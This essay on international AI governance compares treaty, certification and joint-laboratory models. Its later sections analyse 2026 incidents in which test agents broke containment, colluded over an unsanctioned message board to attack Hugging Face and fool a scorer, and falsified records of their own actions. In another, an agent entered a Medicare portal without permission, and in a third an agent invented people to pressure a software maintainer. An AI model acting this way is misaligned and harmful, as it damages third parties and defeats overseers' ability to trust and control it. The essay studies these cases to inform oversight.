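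The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Üzümcü used to lead, is in some ways better evidence for an international AI agency than the IAEA, because the convention it enforces makes no exception for great powers. Its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared chemical weapons, and the United States finished in 2023. The organisation's experience in Syria also shows the limits of relying on states' declarations. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding gaps in what it had declared, and the organisation's investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for sarin attacks in 2017.

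Most armies had little use for chemical weapons by the time states agreed to ban them, but both governments want more frontier AI. The organisation's success therefore doesn't show that they would open their laboratories.

Infectious disease is a weaker example. Governments have to notify the World Health Organization of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but the organisation cannot send investigators into a country that refuses them. This arrangement is closer to the US-China incident channel than to an inspectorate.

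The Elders also write that the aim of cooperation "is not to slow progress". This makes negotiations easier to begin, but it cannot hold in every case. If an agency finds that a company's newest model fails the common standard, the standard has no effect unless the company has to wait.

### What the American and Chinese experts proposed

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations for the US and Chinese governments in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. They belong to a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, which began in October 2019 according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

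The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report, describes the main recommendations:

- Only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications or on strategically important infrastructure. This is Sisson's proposal.
- AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang wants explicit red lines on both, and protection for energy, finance and health care.
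- The two countries should agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to excuse different degrees of autonomy. Jiang proposed this too.
- The two armed forces should have their own hotline for AI incidents, also Jiang's idea.

The word "safeguards" in the headline is misleading because in nuclear diplomacy it means inspections. These recommendations concern what armed forces do with AI. None would create an agency, admit inspectors to a laboratory or limit how much compute a developer may use, so a company could train a superintelligence while both governments followed all of them.

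The recommendations are sensible for their own purpose. Jiang worries that one country's defensive system will respond automatically to suspicious activity, the other country will mistake the response for an attack, and both will be retaliating before anyone understands what happened. A hotline could help if somebody answered it quickly. But in January, months before Jiang's proposal appeared, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questioned how useful the existing military crisis line is, arguing that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. If a new AI hotline had the same problem, the exchange Jiang fears could be over before anyone picked up. Sisson's rule is probably more useful, because it would stop some of these exchanges from starting.

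Neither the Chinese nor the US government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China has an obvious office to negotiate them, since its foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI along with nuclear weapons and missiles. In the US, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI.

The official talks may not achieve even this. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating them as an arms control negotiation, and says that even agreed red lines on matters like cyber operations and military escalation are too much to hope for in their next phase.

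### Certifying countries and using trade

Robert Trager and colleagues tried to avoid sending international inspectors into laboratories at all. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), they propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each country to deal with its own companies. It would work roughly like this:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a country regulates civilian AI.
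2. Its auditors check whether a country's laws and regulators meet them, and certify the country if they do.
3. The country's own regulator licenses and inspects developers.
4. Members refuse imports from uncertified countries if AI went into making them, and can also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

Aviation already works in a similar way. The UN's aviation agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States makes its own assessments. When American officials judged India's supervision inadequate in 2014, Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States. India fixed enough to regain its rating the next year, without foreign inspectors having to run its airlines.

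The design protects national secrets, because a foreign auditor reads laws and interviews regulators and need not see a model. It also gives a government a commercial reason to join. But the use of AI in making a product is harder to detect than an Indian aircraft at an American airport. If a German carmaker designs a gearbox with a model from an uncertified country, nothing in the gearbox shows it. A customs officer can only check the paperwork, and the carmaker itself may not know which model its software supplier used.

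Trade pressure also works best on countries that would lose more from being shut out of a market than the countries shutting them out. India had a strong reason to comply. But if the United States stayed out of the organisation, Europe would have to refuse American software, medicines and aircraft, or admit that the rule applied only to smaller countries. China would be almost as hard to exclude.

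Trager and colleagues limited the scheme to civilian AI, presumably because few governments would let outsiders assess their military work. The limit makes the scheme easier for governments to accept, but a defence ministry could then train a superintelligence without affecting its country's certificate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Trager and others, addresses this kind of problem by examining how states could check each other's AI work more directly. Certification could still be valuable well before superintelligence exists, for instance if it got fifty countries to require incident reports and competent auditors.

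### One laboratory for the most advanced work

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose a single international laboratory to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would fund it together, keep it highly secure, share its benefits and forbid such work everywhere else. Companies could still make narrow systems, such as one that reads X-rays. Miotti later made the case for prohibition, in 2026.

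The common comparison with CERN is misleading. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so its members have little to gain from seizing it. A laboratory close to building superintelligence would have to keep its results secret, and whoever seized it might gain more power than any government has ever had.

A closer precedent is the 1946 American plan for an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic work. Its scientific advisers thought that inspection alone would fail, partly because good scientists would not want careers as inspectors, and inspectors would fall behind the people they were inspecting. They thought an authority that did its own research would know what to look for. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working.

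### Who would oversee the laboratory?

A body meant to keep superintelligence out of anyone's sole possession would itself be its sole possessor. A rough calculation shows why some people accept that. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance a year of losing control of a system:

chance that at least one loses control = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

A single laboratory would be safer on this measure even if its own risk were 5 per cent. But if a general or a faction of the staff captured it, nobody could resist them, whereas if there were ten similar laboratories and they captured one, the other nine could.

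Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis would reply that power is concentrating anyway, in a few companies that answer to their shareholders, and that a body answering to many governments is a better place for it. They would add that a laboratory without competitors could take as long as it needed. The second argument is better, because the accord's auditors could not remove commercial pressure. The first depends on the governments keeping real control after signing.

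Votes on a council would not stop the host country from seizing a joint laboratory, since its soldiers could get there before the other members met. Members could spread the laboratory over several sites and split the key to the stored weights so that at least three of five governments would have to agree to unlock them. But splitting the key protects the model only while it is in storage. Once the model is running, its weights are in use inside the chips, and the engineers who operate them have access that a distant government doesn't.

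Later proposals have tried to divide the power. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti also helped write, would make the laboratory, the commission that sets its rules and the tribunal that settles disputes separate bodies. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested pairing a CERN-like project with an IAEA-like monitor. There is a good American precedent for separating such roles. Until 1974 one commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up because critics thought it too lenient towards the industry.

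In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill looked for a structure that the United States might accept. Starting in 1964, the Intelsat consortium built the first global satellite communications network. Members held votes in proportion to their investment, so the United States began with 61 per cent, and its share fell as other countries invested more. An AI project with this structure could start with the United States and its allies. But China would probably see a laboratory with an American voting majority as American, and might race against it.

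The MAGIC paper explicitly leaves open whether governments would agree to ban all advanced AI work outside the joint laboratory, and how they would enforce the ban. Governments would need much the same inspections as those in MIRI's draft treaty. If they could enforce the ban, they would already have removed most of the pressure to race, and could consider whether to build the laboratory at all.

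Advocates of a joint laboratory can answer that somebody has to learn how to make such systems safe, and that a country is more likely to keep a ban if it expects a share of what the laboratory produces. MIRI's draft reverses the order, putting the halt first and a globally monitored project much later. That would delay the benefits, but nobody would have to trust a single laboratory with superintelligence until there was evidence that anyone could control it.

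## What the incidents of 2026 showed about outside checking

No international AI inspectorate has a track record to judge, but several incidents in the summer of 2026 tested existing oversight arrangements. In each, a company or a government institute was training or evaluating AI models, and the models got into outside computers or approached real people without permission. The most important facts for oversight are who noticed, how soon, and whom they told.

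### The victim noticed first

In July, OpenAI used ExploitGym to test how well models can find and use weaknesses in software. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that it never meant to release. Both worked as agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one. They were not supposed to have internet access, but some of the agents got online and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

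| Date | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to an earlier run of the test; they let it continue |
| 5 July | | A second alert; staff find that agents have taken over an internal server and shut it down |
| 7 July | | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into its main systems | |
| 16 July | Announces the attack, source unknown | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
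| 19 July | | An alert about its own servers, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Recognises the stolen credentials OpenAI has found | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | Tells the public |

Hugging Face detected the break-in through its own monitoring and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI found its part in the attack through an alert about something else. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own. The public learned who was responsible five days after learning of the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

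Five days is fairly quick, but the weeks before the attack look worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using internet access it should not have had. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

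The monitoring tool therefore worked in June, but people made the wrong decision about what it had found, which a better tool would not have prevented. A rule that such an alert halts the test until somebody outside the team approves a restart might have prevented it, though it would also cause some needless delays.

Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. It needed an AI model to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It used a freely downloadable model instead. Any outside investigator could have the same problem unless developers arrange access in advance.

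### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then let three outsiders examine what its agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. At its height, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board took part, although they recognised in their written reasoning that the activity was unethical and outside the task.

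The investigation also clarified the agents' motive. Fortune (2026) had described them as looking for answers that would let them pass the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy, because locking the answers away would do little about agents trying to deceive the scorer. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete by the permitted route. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in ExploitGym were of this kind.

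The investigators had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they questioned nine of its researchers. When the first data was incomplete, the company invited them back twice. The investigators estimate that the final data covers a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

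OpenAI still controlled a good deal:

- It agreed to seven questions. The investigators could not examine whether its safeguards had been adequate, whether its repairs would work, or how training had produced the behaviour.
- It supplied the data. The investigators could ask for more but could not search the company's systems themselves, and they could not run the main model involved.
- It could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what they note, which includes some context about how the main model was trained and used.

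The investigators also had far more text than three people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The same model ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and siding with the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

I would trust the report's main numbers because the report explains the methods behind them and where they could be wrong. But a regulator would also want to know why OpenAI let the test continue in June, a question outside the agreed scope. METR wants future investigations to trace such behaviour to the training that caused it, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

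### Twelve weeks in Australia

The Australian case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. When a government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some data, the agent got in without permission. It copied aggregate health statistics and internal file names but apparently no patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

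OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, after 54 days, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). It had begun reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack, and might not have looked otherwise. The Australian government had not noticed the access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

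OpenAI then waited another 30 days. On 10 September it emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, takes security tips from the public. Documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that agency staff found the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The documents also show that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

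Sam Altman met the deputy prime minister in early September, about a week before the email. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, though it is unclear whether Altman knew. A company with that kind of access could have reached a senior official in an afternoon. The government was slow too, since a message about a new kind of intrusion should not wait in an inbox that staff check once a day.

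OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the response had not been good enough. He said the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to warn New South Wales within 48 hours about another instance of improper access. That would be much faster than 54 days, but it is the company's own account of one case.

### When the evaluator causes the incident

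An outside evaluator can have the same kind of accident as a developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had one in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability.

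In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious incident, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Scientific American reported that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert.

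The counts do not give a reliable rate for each model. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones, so the runs were not independent. The other five models had no incidents, but this is also weak evidence because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 3 per cent of runs would have about a 76 per cent chance (0.97⁹) of completing nine runs without an incident.

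AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. Staff ended every run within an hour. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test in real time, and it admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

Private testers face the same danger. Incidents have also occurred during tests run by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for developers. In another test in May, Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three real companies, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, which does not identify the tester.

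The conditions that make a cyber evaluation informative also make it dangerous. Leaving the filters on hides part of the model's ability, and closing the network hides how it would behave on the real internet. A difficult task shows the limits of a model's skill but also encourages it to look for ways around the rules. AISI found that mistakes in its instructions had made some tasks look impossible to complete as intended, though agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

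Evaluations should continue despite these incidents. The models had these tendencies before AISI tested them, and customers or criminals might otherwise have discovered them first. But each new evaluator with an unfiltered model is another place where an accident can start, so a law that gives evaluators deeper access should also set containment rules. Auditors who only examine a company's controls, as under the White House Accord, do not need to run such tests.

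### How to score a model that cheats

Evaluators also have to decide how to interpret results that a model got by cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. METR gave three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because the time horizon depends on how it scores cheating.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person about eight hours. It solves 45 properly, fails 35 and cheats on 20, perhaps by tricking the scoring program into recording a pass.

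| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As a failure | 45 of 100, or 45 per cent |
| Leaves those attempts out | 45 of 80, or 56 per cent |
| As a success | 65 of 100, or 65 per cent |

The model's time horizon is below eight hours under the first method and above it under the other two. If a law required extra safeguards for models with time horizons of eight hours or more, whether it covered this model would depend on the scoring method.

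Counting cheating as failure measures how reliably the model does the work it was asked to do, which matters to an employer. But it can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids guessing whether the model could have solved those tasks, but skews the sample if the model cheats mostly on the hardest ones. Counting them as successes overstates the model's ordinary skill, but may be the right measure for somebody worried about loss of control, because it includes the ability to get a result by any available means. An evaluator should publish all three figures, along with the number of attempts that involved cheating.

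That number is uncertain too. In the Hugging Face investigation, at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, showed an agent falsifying the record of its own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but could not rule out subtler cases. Evaluators can get a minimum figure for cheating from tasks with no honest solution, since any pass must be a cheat, but such tasks also encourage cheating.

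### The incidents nobody noticed

All these cases are known because they were detected and disclosed. OpenAI found the Medicare access by reviewing billions of runs. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found nothing similar on Australian sites. A developer that had never searched could also say it had found nothing. The number of disclosed incidents therefore cannot show which company's models are safest, and a rise may partly reflect more thorough searching.

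None of these models was superintelligent. The agents at OpenAI left tens of thousands of messages that people could later read, and a volunteer maintainer saw through the agent at AISI. A much more capable system might leave fewer traces, so the containment of these incidents is weak evidence that anyone could contain such a system. The incidents also provide little evidence about what goals it would have. These agents were trying to finish tasks that people had given them, and AISI cannot yet say when its agents understood that their targets were real.

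One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. It seems to me that it was a major warning, since agents that should have been isolated cooperated on a crime none of them was asked to commit. We can only guess whether there will be another.

### What faster reporting would have changed

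A reporting deadline usually starts when a company discovers an incident. Suppose OpenAI had been under a duty to notify Australia within 72 hours. The 30 days between discovery and notice would have shrunk to three, but the 54 days before discovery would have stayed the same:

54 + 3 = 57 days, instead of 84

Shortening the first delay requires monitoring, but a law can shorten the second. The law would need a broad enough definition, because a duty like Illinois's, which covers loss of control only when somebody is hurt, would probably have missed the Medicare case.

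Australia is now considering such a duty. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, including one that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Infobae overstated this recommendation in its headline, which said that companies will have to report at once when an agent gets out of control. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government did not release the review's findings, so outsiders still cannot judge why the portal's own defences detected nothing.

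The government also plans a regulator that could fine companies and evaluate models independently, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Companies that report promptly would probably get some protection from penalties. This protection is sensible because a company that expects a fine for every disclosure has a reason not to search its old records. But it should not cover ignoring an alert, because that would reward the mistake made on 27 June.

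The incidents make a good case for outside access, but more for investigating incidents than for detecting them. No visiting auditor raised the alarm in any of them. Hugging Face caught the attack on itself, OpenAI found the Medicare access, and AISI noticed its own accident. Outsiders helped afterwards by establishing what the agents had been trying to do. They could have done more with the right to choose their questions and publish the answers, which an invitation from the developer does not give them.

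The 2026 incidents most strongly support control of test environments. The agents at OpenAI and AISI were in training or under evaluation, with safeguards reduced or switched off, so checks that began at release would have come too late. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but if it is true, OpenAI was monitoring its customers' agents more closely than the agents it was running internally.

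An inspection before the test might not have prevented the attack, because the agents used a weakness that nobody knew about. Live monitoring would have had a better chance if a named person had been required to stop the run after a serious alarm. The same rules should apply to evaluators. AISI chose to publish its mistake and plans to have METR review it, but a private tester's contract may let the client decide whether to disclose a mistake.
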